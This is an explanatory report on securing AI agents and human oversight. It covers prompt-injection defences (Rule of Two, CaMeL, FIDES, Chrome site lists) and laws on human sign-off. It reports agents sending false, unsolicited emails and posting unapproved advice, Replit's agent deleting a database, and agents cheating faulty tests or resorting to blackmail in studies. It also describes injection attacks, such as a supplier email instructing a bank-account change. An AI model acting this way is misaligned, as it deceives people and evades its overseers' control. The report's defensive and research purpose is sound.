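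The firm has the same problem with its auditor. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the agent tried to send raw invoice rows instead of totals. An automated reviewer may refuse such a transfer, but it is more dependable to keep the agent that writes to the auditor from reading the raw rows at all. The "rule of two" for combining an agent's abilities is based partly on this idea.

### Messages nobody asked for

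Agents have also contacted people without leaking anything. In AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals together. The project's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that over two weeks in late 2025, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. The agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

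Most of the emails contained false claims. The agents were promoting a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits. Heifer International, the only charity that replied, turned it down, but the agents later told other charities that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. The agents were pursuing their operators' goal of reducing global poverty as much as they could, and no attacker was involved.

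On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 was pursuing a goal of doing random acts of kindness when it emailed Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, six paragraphs of thanks for his career. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructs how it found Pike's address in the public record of a code change. The model had already written to two other well-known language designers that morning. Pike was furious and said so publicly.

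Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, responded that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and probably should have done so sooner. Willison first thought this a poor solution, since the team could have removed the agents' email accounts. Then he realised that agents with an unrestricted browser could sign up for free accounts elsewhere. Removing the accounts would therefore have worked only if the team had also limited the agents' network access. But that would have defeated the purpose of the experiment, which is to see what agents can do in the real world.

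Willison objected less to the errors in the emails than to the lack of human review, which the project has since added. According to Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, an agent must submit the recipient and the message before contacting a person, and the staff approve the message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. They chose this test because the agents often overestimated how much their messages would help people, or didn't consider it at all.

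This is a sensible test, and a user's own approval wouldn't guarantee that it's met, since users may care more about their goals than about a stranger's time. But the approval requirement seems to depend on agents following instructions. The staff tell agents to request approval and not to proceed after a refusal, but the agents keep their browsers and email accounts. Agents also don't need approval to answer someone who wrote first. That avoids a lot of pointless review, but in a firm with private data it would let an attacker start a conversation with an agent by sending an email.

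Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, published two emails he had received. The sender of one described itself as an autonomous Claude agent with 24 hours to turn a cryptocurrency wallet's $4.75 into $10. It said its three rules were not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and not to pass itself off as human. If the account is true, the operator had thought about fraud, but none of these rules barred the agent from writing to strangers. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, supposed that the models had learned from their training data that he was someone to contact about security problems.

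An agent's message can do harm even if it stays inside the company. In March 2026, a Meta engineer had an internal agent analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The Information reported that the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, another employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours employees had unauthorised access to sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said that no user data had been mishandled.

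Blocking outside contact would not have stopped this post, because the forum was internal. Requiring approval for posts might have stopped it, if the engineer had read the answer closely enough to see the mistake. The employee who acted on the advice could also have checked it, so the missing approval was only part of the cause.

### Approved recipients and drafts

The practical control for an office assistant is usually a list of people it may write to. The harness checks every address in a message, including those in the copy fields, and sends the message only if all of them are on the list. Any other message waits for approval. The small firm might start with the auditor and its own staff, and add suppliers once the assistant has shown that it writes to them sensibly.

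The list of allowed recipients should contain full addresses where possible. If the firm allowed every address at a large public mail provider, the assistant could write to anyone with an account there. A group address is also risky, because the firm may not know who receives the messages. The list works only if the assistant has no other way to send mail, so its browser and scripts need limits too.

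For everyone else, the assistant can save drafts for the bookkeeper to send. This gives her a chance to catch both a leaked bank statement and a rude demand for payment, but she has to read the attachment as well as the text.

Purchases need the same treatment, because an order is a message that also commits the firm to pay. The assistant can fill a shopping cart and stop before placing the order. OpenAI takes a simpler approach in Lockdown Mode by disabling its shopping agent.

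### What the agent can no longer do

The clearest drawback of blocking outside contact is that the agent can't get current information. An agent that compares suppliers' prices from stored pages may recommend a supplier that raised its prices last week. A stored copy is usually enough for questions about accounting rules that rarely change. The firm could also have a separate agent, with no access to the firm's records, look up live prices and pass them on.

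Blocking network access stops coding agents from installing packages, which many projects need to run. An allowlist that includes the usual package sites restores most of this ability, but it also lets in any harmful packages those sites carry. Someone could instead install what the project needs before the agent starts. Some tools don't work even with a broad allowlist. For example, Docker, which many programmers use to run software in containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users have to let Docker commands run outside it.

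Less obviously, blocking outside contact can also prevent an agent from telling anyone that something is wrong. If an invoice looks forged, an employee might phone the supplier, but an agent without outside contact can't. If it is also working at night, when nobody is reading its messages, it can stop, carry on regardless or find a way around the obstacle.

OpenAI said one cause of its July incident was difficult tasks that models had no safe way to exit. It is now training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is broken or impossible. A firm that uses a model can't retrain it, but can give it a way to report problems inside the organisation.

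### An internal way to report problems

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested whether agents behave differently when they can report a fault to an independent authority. Eight models attempted nine programming problems with faulty automatic tests, which could reject a correct solution. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers directly into its program or by altering the tests. Some agents had a reporting tool, some had a written policy against cheating, and some had both. Each model attempted each problem five times under each condition, making 360 runs per condition.

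| What the agents had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither tool nor policy | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool and policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never cheated. The remaining cases of cheating all came from two Gemini models, one of which had cheated more often than usual when it had only the tool or only the policy. Agents solved 52.5% of the problems with both measures and 50.6% with neither, so they weren't simply using the tool to give up. However, the uncertainty is wide enough that the measures could have lowered the solve rate by about five percentage points. The cost per run didn't change detectably.

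The reports also helped find faults. They identified a real fault 99.4% of the time, compared with 85.8% for monitoring the agents' reasoning and code comments. The reports raised the share of faults detected by 10.1 percentage points over monitoring alone.

The experiment used only nine problems, and without the measures, cheating ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% of runs depending on the problem. Gomez also left out six models that had cheated too rarely in a first test, so the average benefit across all models would probably be smaller. The experiment involved faulty tests, not emails to strangers. In Gomez's earlier study of a scenario where agents could resort to blackmail, a reporting channel reduced harmful actions from 38.73% to 1.21% across ten models. Together, the two studies make it plausible that agents are less likely to respond to a problem harmfully when they can report it, but nobody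 has shown this for unwanted contact.

An internal channel also fits what developers want their models to do about suspected crimes. In its published guidance for Claude, Anthropic discusses an agent that finds evidence of massive fraud by the organisation it works for. Anthropic prefers that the agent raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic steps alone, and reserves independent action for cases with overwhelming evidence and extremely high stakes. An agent often lacks context that would explain what it has seen, and somebody may have planted the evidence to provoke it. An agent could also repeat a mistaken accusation in many conversations at once.

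An internal report may go to the person responsible for the fraud, such as a bookkeeper who is paying herself through a fake supplier. The firm could have the harness send every report to both the owner and the bookkeeper, with the recipients fixed so that the assistant supplies only the text. An attacker who took over the assistant could then use the channel to mislead the owner, but not to send the firm's data outside.

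## Breaking up dangerous combinations of abilities

The small firm's assistant reads email from anyone, sees the firm's accounts and writes to people outside. These are ordinary abilities for an office assistant, but together they let a stranger steal the firm's data by emailing the assistant. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named this combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta".

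An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data from an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate externally. If the attacker sends an email asking for last year's bank statements, the agent may open the accounts, copy the statements and send them to the address in the email. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this attack, because the attacker then can't give the instruction, reach the data or receive it.

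Willison lists 17 cases from April 2023 to June 2025 in which products from companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were vulnerable to this kind of theft. The companies usually fixed the problem by blocking the route by which data could leave. People who connect an agent to tools of their own choice can't count on such fixes, because the danger may come from a combination that no company tested. A single tool can also supply all three abilities. GitHub's MCP server, for example, let an agent read problem reports written by strangers, access private projects and publish text in public ones.

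### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input,
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting a file or paying a bill. Including it makes Meta's rule wider than the trifecta, which covers only data theft. If a forged email gets the assistant to pay a fraudster, it may reveal no secrets, but the rule still covers it because the payment changes state.

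If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires the agent to be supervised, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule is meant to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

The firm's assistant has all three properties. To let it work unattended, the firm would have to remove one:

| What the assistant keeps | What it does | What it can no longer do |
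|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input and private data | Reads the mailbox and accounts, matches invoices with payments, prepares drafts | Send messages, pay bills or change the ledger by itself |
| Private data and action | Works from records that staff have checked, pays bills, writes to the auditor | Read incoming mail or the web |
| Untrusted input and action | Answers general questions sent to a public address, looks things up online | See the accounts or the shared mailbox, so it can't match invoices |

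The version that can't take actions suits this firm best because most of the work is reading and matching, though the bookkeeper still has to send the messages and make the payments. In the version without untrusted input, she would have to enter every invoice herself, which is much of the work she wanted to hand over. The version without private data couldn't do the bookkeeping, though it could tell callers the opening hours.

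Meta would also let the version of the assistant that otherwise cannot take actions send messages to trusted recipients. The assistant could then write to the auditor without approval, but this is safe only if the auditor is allowed to see everything the assistant can read. In Hossain and colleagues' example, the auditor was supposed to see only totals.

### Why splitting the work can fail

The firm might try to keep all the abilities by dividing them among several agents that each follow the rule. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes such a team, built to pay a small firm's suppliers. Only the email agent read incoming mail, and it could do nothing else. Other agents checked invoices, approved payments and made them, and a coordinator managed the list of suppliers' bank accounts.

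Each agent followed the Rule of Two, but the team as a whole broke it. The email agent passed text to the invoice agent, which passed it to the coordinator and wrote notes in a ledger that the approval and payment agents read. Alhindi's check treats the team as a network. The team breaks the rule if untrusted text and private data can both reach the same agent, directly or through other agents, and that agent can change state.

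To test the prediction, Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the supplier's mailbox. The email contained an instruction for any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 23 of 40 runs the instruction reached the coordinator, and in seven the coordinator changed the account. No money was lost in the test, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account, but the supplier's next payment would have gone to the new one.

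Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small program that contained no model and extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. The agents used GPT-4o mini, an old model, and current models would probably be better at ignoring the note, but the fix doesn't depend on the model. The firm also loses very little, because matching an invoice rarely requires more than those fields. The fix wouldn't work for an agent that summarises customers' complaints, because that agent needs the text itself.

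### One-way switches

An agent can sometimes have all three abilities in one session, as long as it never has all three at once. Meta gives the example of an agent that browses the internet without access to internal systems, then loses its ability to communicate when it gains access to them.

The firm could use this to check whether it overpays for paper. The assistant first looks up prices online, with no access to the accounts. The harness then cuts off the network and all outgoing messages before giving the assistant access to the accounts, so it can compare the prices with what the firm paid. A web page may contain a planted instruction to send out the accounts, but the assistant can't send anything once it can read the accounts.

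The harness must not switch communication back on afterwards, because the planted instruction and the accounts are now both in the model's context. To go online again, the assistant needs a new session that starts without notes from the old one, since notes can carry secrets and instructions.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a way to enforce this. The system that grants access records every property the session has ever had, and keeps each one on record even after the agent gives up the access that created it. Helper agents inherit the record, and an agent can't clear it by requesting a new session. The proposal is untested and stricter than Meta's rule. It would block the price check because the session once had outside communication. That seems unnecessary if the harness has cut communication off, though it would protect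 the firm if the agent had left a program running that could still send data.

### Following the data

Removing abilities cannot stop attacks that use a function the task requires. On the banking and Slack (workplace chat) tasks in AgentDojo, the public test of prompt injection, Alhindi gave an agent only the functions each task needed. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 48% to 7%. Every attack that still worked used a required function, and in about half of them the agent used its payment function to pay the attacker. The agent needed that function to pay the user's bill, so to block these attacks the harness would have had to track where the account number came from.

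*Information-flow control* tracks data by attaching labels to it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses one label to record whether data is trusted and another to list who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read the result. For example, an auditor who may read an invoice list but not a bank statement may not read a report based on both.

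The harness then checks two rules before a tool call. An important action may go ahead only if it is based on trusted data, and a message may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. These rules would have stopped the raw invoice rows from reaching the auditor. They would also have stopped the permitted totals, because those come from the same rows, unless someone had added a rule that relabels totals.

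Labels alone make an agent nearly useless for some work, because once the model has read one email from outside, everything it produces counts as untrusted and the harness blocks its next payment. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The harness stores the email and gives the planning model only a name for it, such as "email 1". The planning model can forward "email 1" to the bookkeeper without reading it. If the task requires a summary, a second model with no tools reads the email and writes one, which the harness stores under another name.

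When the plan depends on what the email contains, the planning model can send the second model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the email contains an invoice. An attacker may cause a wrong answer, but can't use a yes or no to pass instructions to the planning model.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, fixes the plan before any model reads untrusted content. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes how a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program. The firm's program might find this week's invoices, extract the amounts, compare them with the orders, and pay the invoices that match. Ordinary software runs the program, and a separate model without tools extracts the amounts. A note in an invoice can't add a step that emails the bank statements, but it could still change an extracted value. CaMeL therefore also tags each value with its source and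 permitted readers, and checks the tags at every tool call. The firm could have it refuse any payment to an account number that came from an email.

### What these systems cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The percentages are tasks completed when there was no attack, and the attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark had misjudged:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
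|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stopped every attack, but average task completion across the four settings fell from about 84% to 42%. Hiding untrusted text raised it only to 50%.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a similar drop for CaMeL in a rerun of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, with three runs of each. With its data checks off, CaMeL completed 67% of tasks with one model and 71% with another. With the checks on, it completed 37.5% with either model. Attacks succeeded in none of the 588 attacked runs that finished with the checks on, and in five of the 622 that finished with them off. The fixed plan therefore provided most of the protection, while the data checks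 caused most of the drop in completed tasks.

A careful firm might want to block some of the tasks that the checks prevent. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as paying a bill. The checks block this because someone else could have written the file.

### What 2026 work has improved

Garby and colleagues built an agent, RANDORI, that restores the ability to do many of these tasks. Its planning model can allow the use of a piece of untrusted data, such as the amount on a bill the user has asked it to pay. The model makes this exception before it reads anything from outside, so an attacker can't manipulate it into making one. RANDORI also runs its plan on invented data first, so that it can correct errors without exposure to hostile text.

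With GPT-5.2, RANDORI completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share that CaMeL completed with its checks on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels can't prevent this, because the user had told the agent to trust the file. The comparison somewhat overstates RANDORI's advantage, because RANDORI enforces only part of CaMeL's policy and the test covers only banking.

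The researchers also produced a computer-checked proof that RANDORI's software tracks labels correctly. Such tracking is easy to get wrong. In CaMeL, they found a leak that occurs when a step doesn't happen. For example, a program might change a value only if the bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the value as secret only when the program changes it. If the value stays the same, CaMeL treats it as public, even though it reveals that the balance is high.

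Another weakness appears when CaMeL agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague named Julie. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction. A coordinating agent pasted the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the details to an outsider as well as to Julie. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data.

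They tested this on a version of AgentDojo for teams, without any data policies. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs with ordinary agents, 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced completion for those two models by less than one additional percentage point.

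Better models therefore seem to lose less performance when they must plan without seeing the data. They won't help with tasks that require the agent to act on text from an untrusted source. TypeGuard, another 2026 system, completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its data policies and 8 with them. According to the TypeGuard paper, many of these tasks involve data flows that no secure policy would allow.

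Someone also has to decide on the labels. Michael and Roesner point out that CaMeL and FIDES build the same policies into the system for every user, and that systems with user labels often let people label their own requests but not outside data or tools. A firm that wants its auditor to see totals but not individual rows would need a developer to set that up.

### Websites an agent may read and websites it may use

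Google Chrome applies a simpler version of the same idea to whole websites. Browsers normally prevent one site from reading a user's data on another. An agent that works across sites can undo this separation, for example by reading a bank balance in one tab and typing it into a form in another.

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a design with two lists of sites for each task. The agent may only read sites on one list, and may read, click and type on sites on the other. Chrome doesn't show the model content from any other site, including advertisements embedded in a page it is allowed to read. A separate checker decides which sites are relevant to the task. The checker doesn't see web content, so a hostile page can't make it add a site.

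If the firm asked the agent to compare paper prices and fill a cart at the cheapest shop, the agent could read several shops' pages but enter text on only one shop's site. A planted instruction could not send it to the website of the firm's bank, because that site has nothing to do with the task. But a false review could still make it choose the wrong paper, and it could still enter anything it had read into the shop's order form.

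The version Chrome had released by December 2025 was simpler and tracked only the sites where the agent may act. Tests in January and February 2026 suggest that browsers still relied heavily on their models. In the University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, researchers stole data across sites through ChatGPT's Atlas browser in agent mode. They found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the conditions for this theft if a prompt injection succeeded.

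### Where the Rule of Two falls short

The rule treats each property as present or absent, but abilities come in degrees. Adding a line to a ledger and emptying a bank account both count as changing state. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, Willison (2025) welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input plus the power to act as "safe", since an agent without access to private data can still do damage. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that such an agent should have no access to any system that matters, and the company changed the label to "lower risk". The reply is fair, but it means a firm must judge which systems matter before it can apply the rule.

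Parkinson and colleagues try to grade access instead. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or permissions. To get a penalty, they multiply the weight by 1/(1 − *φ*), where *φ* is the share of the three dangerous properties the session has already had. The multiplier is 1.5 after one property and 3 after two, and the system always refuses the third. This would steer an agent towards smaller permissions, but the weights are guesses, and nobody has shown that agents would respond to the penalties.

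It is also hard to tell which input is trustworthy. Meta suggests letting an email agent read only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. But Alhindi's attack came from a supplier's real address, and the one by Peters-Gill and colleagues came from the organisation's own database. Many of a firm's records contain text that outsiders wrote, such as names on invoices and comments on orders. An agent that reads only "internal" data may therefore have all three properties without anyone noticing.

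The rule does not address mistakes an agent makes on its own, as Meta acknowledges. An agent limited to reading private data and taking actions satisfies the rule, but it can still delete a live database without an attacker, as Replit's agent did. The AI Village agents sent false claims to charities even though they had little private data to leak. The firm needs backups and narrow permissions whichever two abilities it allows.

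Finally, an agent with all three properties may run if a person approves its actions, but people often approve without reading. Meta itself warns about users who blindly confirm a warning. Approval works better if the harness requests it only when all three properties are present. An assistant that reads and matches all day but can't send anything would give the bookkeeper only a few finished drafts to check.

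### Whether better models make the rule unnecessary

Meta's rule is meant to be temporary, and some people at Anthropic think their product has met the condition for dropping it. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, wrote that the company should have called its August 2026 announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta", referring to Trajectory Labs' failed attacks on auto mode. Peters-Gill and colleagues' results also suggest that newer models resist such attacks better. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with the older GPT-4.1, but in 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and in none of 949 with GPT-5.5. If models ignore planted instructions, it isn't worth a firm giving up half its agent's usefulness to stop them.

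The argument for keeping the rule is that a defence that withstands a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Willison's collection describes *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They tested 12 defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise warn that GPT-5.5's result of zero does not mean it is immune.

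Those 12 defences are older than the current models, so the paper doesn't show that today's models would do as badly. But even a very low attack success rate can matter. Trajectory Labs' result doesn't rule out a rate of 0.4%, and at that rate an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of getting through at least once.

Even if better resistance makes attacks succeed less often, the rule still limits what a successful attack can do. How much a user needs the rule therefore depends on what they could lose. A programmer whose agent works on public code and has no access to passwords gives up a lot by cutting off the internet and protects little. The rule is still worth following for the small firm, because its assistant reads strangers' mail and has access to the bank details, and the bookkeeper can check its outgoing messages in a few minutes a day.

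## Human sign-off on decisions about people

Suppose the small firm advertises for a junior bookkeeper and 200 people apply. Its assistant reads the applications and recommends rejecting 180, and the owner signs off on the rejections. Similarly, bank employees confirm a system's recommendations to refuse loans, and staff in public offices confirm recommendations to stop benefits. A person has to agree before the action takes effect, as at any approval gate, but has a harder question to answer than at other gates.

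### How these decisions differ from tool calls

The bookkeeper can check a payment by comparing its account number with the one on the supplier's last invoice. Nothing in the firm's files shows whether an applicant would do the job well, so the owner has to read the application and form an opinion. The owner will also rarely learn that a rejection was a mistake, because the rejected applicant never gets to do the job. Similarly, a bank finds out which of its loans go unpaid, but not which of the people it refused would have paid.

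Refusing by default when nobody has approved a decision can also cause harm. The firm may owe a late fee if nobody approves a payment, and an applicant whom nobody approves doesn't get the job. For a benefit, the safer default is to keep paying until someone has looked at the case.

Most of the harm from a wrong decision about a person falls on someone outside the firm. In the earlier payment example, the firm weighed the loss from a bad payment against the cost of review, and it bore both. But a firm that rejects the best applicant and hires the second best loses little, while the person it rejected may spend months out of work. A firm that considered only its own losses would therefore spend too little on review. This is a good reason for the law to require a minimum level of review, and to let the person affected ask for an explanation or contest the result.

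### What European data protection law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

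There are three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The organisation must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

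Organizations cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee sign each one. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An owner who signed 180 rejections without opening an application would not meet that standard.

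A related case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

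The CJEU rejected that division of roles in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. The CJEU held that when a bank relies this heavily on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. The calculation is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies, even if the person hasn't objected.

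The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it lacks the information. The same reasoning might apply to a company that sells rankings of job applicants, if employers reject nearly everyone with a low rank. But the CJEU did not say how much thought a bank employee has to give a case before the score stops being decisive. If a reviewer often departed from the score for reasons found in the file, it would be harder to argue that the score had decided the outcome.

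Article 22 is binding and already applies. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing it as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The digital rights group EDRi wrote in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft from the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026, but that talks on a final text could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own.

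Britain has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Under these articles, a decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", which makes the quality of review part of the legal definition. They also allow automated decisions in more circumstances than the EU does, as long as the organisation provides safeguards.

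### What the EU AI Act adds

The GDPR mainly covers whether decisions about people may be fully automated, while the EU's AI Act regulates the system itself and the people who oversee it. The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit checks on individuals and eligibility for public benefits.

Article 14 of the Act requires the developers of such systems to make effective human oversight possible. In the text that appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a system must be able to:

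- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output, and
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the version of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

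For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. The owner must be able to overrule the assistant's ranking, but the article doesn't require them to read every application. Its rule on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces) is the closest to the approval gates in earlier sections. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

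A false match can lead the police to the wrong person, so the extra reviewer seems worthwhile, provided the two check separately. But the Act leaves room for a fairly light check, because its recital 73 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) allows both reviewers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The Act also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where EU or national law treats the rule as disproportionate, though a false match can do particularly serious harm in these areas.

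None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk uses such as employment and credit were due on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both new dates. In the meantime, an employer in the EU that uses an AI system to reject applicants still has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

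### A framework written for agents

The EU drafted both laws before agents were in common use. In January 2026, Singapore published guidance specifically for agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents.

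Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's tools and data before they start using it, and define the important points at which a person has to approve its actions. High-stakes and irreversible actions are the main candidates for approval, much as in the sorting schemes for tool calls. Organisations should also train the people who approve actions and check regularly that their oversight works. This training and checking matters more for decisions about people, because a bad hiring decision doesn't produce an error message. The regulator updated the framework on 20 May 2026 with case studies from companies, including some on automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

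The framework is voluntary, so a company can't be fined just for ignoring it. But as Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Requiring an employee to approve an agent's decision doesn't transfer that responsibility to the employee.

### What makes a sign-off meaningful

A reviewer needs real authority to say no. Formal permission is not enough if saying no is more awkward than agreeing. In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Job centre clerks could change the computer's choice, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, partly because they lacked time and feared repercussions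 from supervisors. An organisation creates the same pressure on a smaller scale if it demands a written reason for every disagreement but none for agreement.

The time needed for a proper review is easy to calculate, and reviewers often don't have it. At ten seconds each, the owner could sign all 180 rejections in half an hour. At five minutes each, which is a short time to read an application, they would take 15 hours. An owner who doesn't have 15 hours could read the 40 applications nearest the cut-off and a random sample of the rest in a few hours, but then most of the rejections would be automated in practice. The firm would need to admit that and find a legal basis for it.

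The reviewer also has to know the work. The bookkeeper may be better than the owner at spotting that an applicant's unusual job title covers the right experience. And the reviewer needs information that didn't come from the system. If the assistant's summary leaves out an applicant's best qualification, even a reviewer who reads it carefully will reject the applicant. It helps to have the reviewer read the original application and note a provisional answer before seeing the recommendation. This reduces the time the system saves, so a large employer might do it only for borderline cases and a random sample.

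Finally, the organisation should record how often reviewers overturn recommendations, as well as the usual log of who approved what. A rate near zero is a warning sign, but no rate shows by itself that review works. Suppose a bank's system recommends refusing 1,000 loans, 50 of them wrongly, and two reviewers each review all of them and overturn 40, a rate of 4%. The first overturns only wrong refusals, so ten mistakes remain. The second overturns cases at random and, on average, corrects two mistakes, leaves 48, and grants 38 loans that the bank should have refused.

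To tell them apart, the bank could have an experienced colleague judge a sample of the same cases without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's answer. If the colleague found that 5% of the recommended refusals were wrong, and the first reviewer had overturned only 0.1%, the first reviewer was correcting at most one mistake in 50. The bank could also follow the loans it granted after overturning a refusal. If they are repaid about as often as other loans, the reviewers are probably seeing something the system misses.

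*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how regulators might check oversight under the AI Act, with options ranging from simple checklists to experiments that measure whether reviewers catch problems. A checklist can establish that the owner received training and has an override button, but only an experiment can show whether the owner notices a bad recommendation. Experiments cost far more, and a regulator could hardly demand one from every small employer. It would be more reasonable to expect them from the companies that sell hiring software to thousands of firms.

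### Whether reviewers correct bad recommendations

The experimental evidence is mostly discouraging. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose among job applicants with advice from a simulated AI, across 1,526 hiring scenarios and 16 high- and low-status occupations. The researchers controlled the quality of the CVs, indicated applicants' race through names and memberships, and varied whether the AI favoured one racial group.

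People who decided without AI, or with an unbiased one, chose applicants of all groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases, so human review passed on most of the system's bias. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised the chance of choosing applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes by 13%, which helps but leaves most of the problem.

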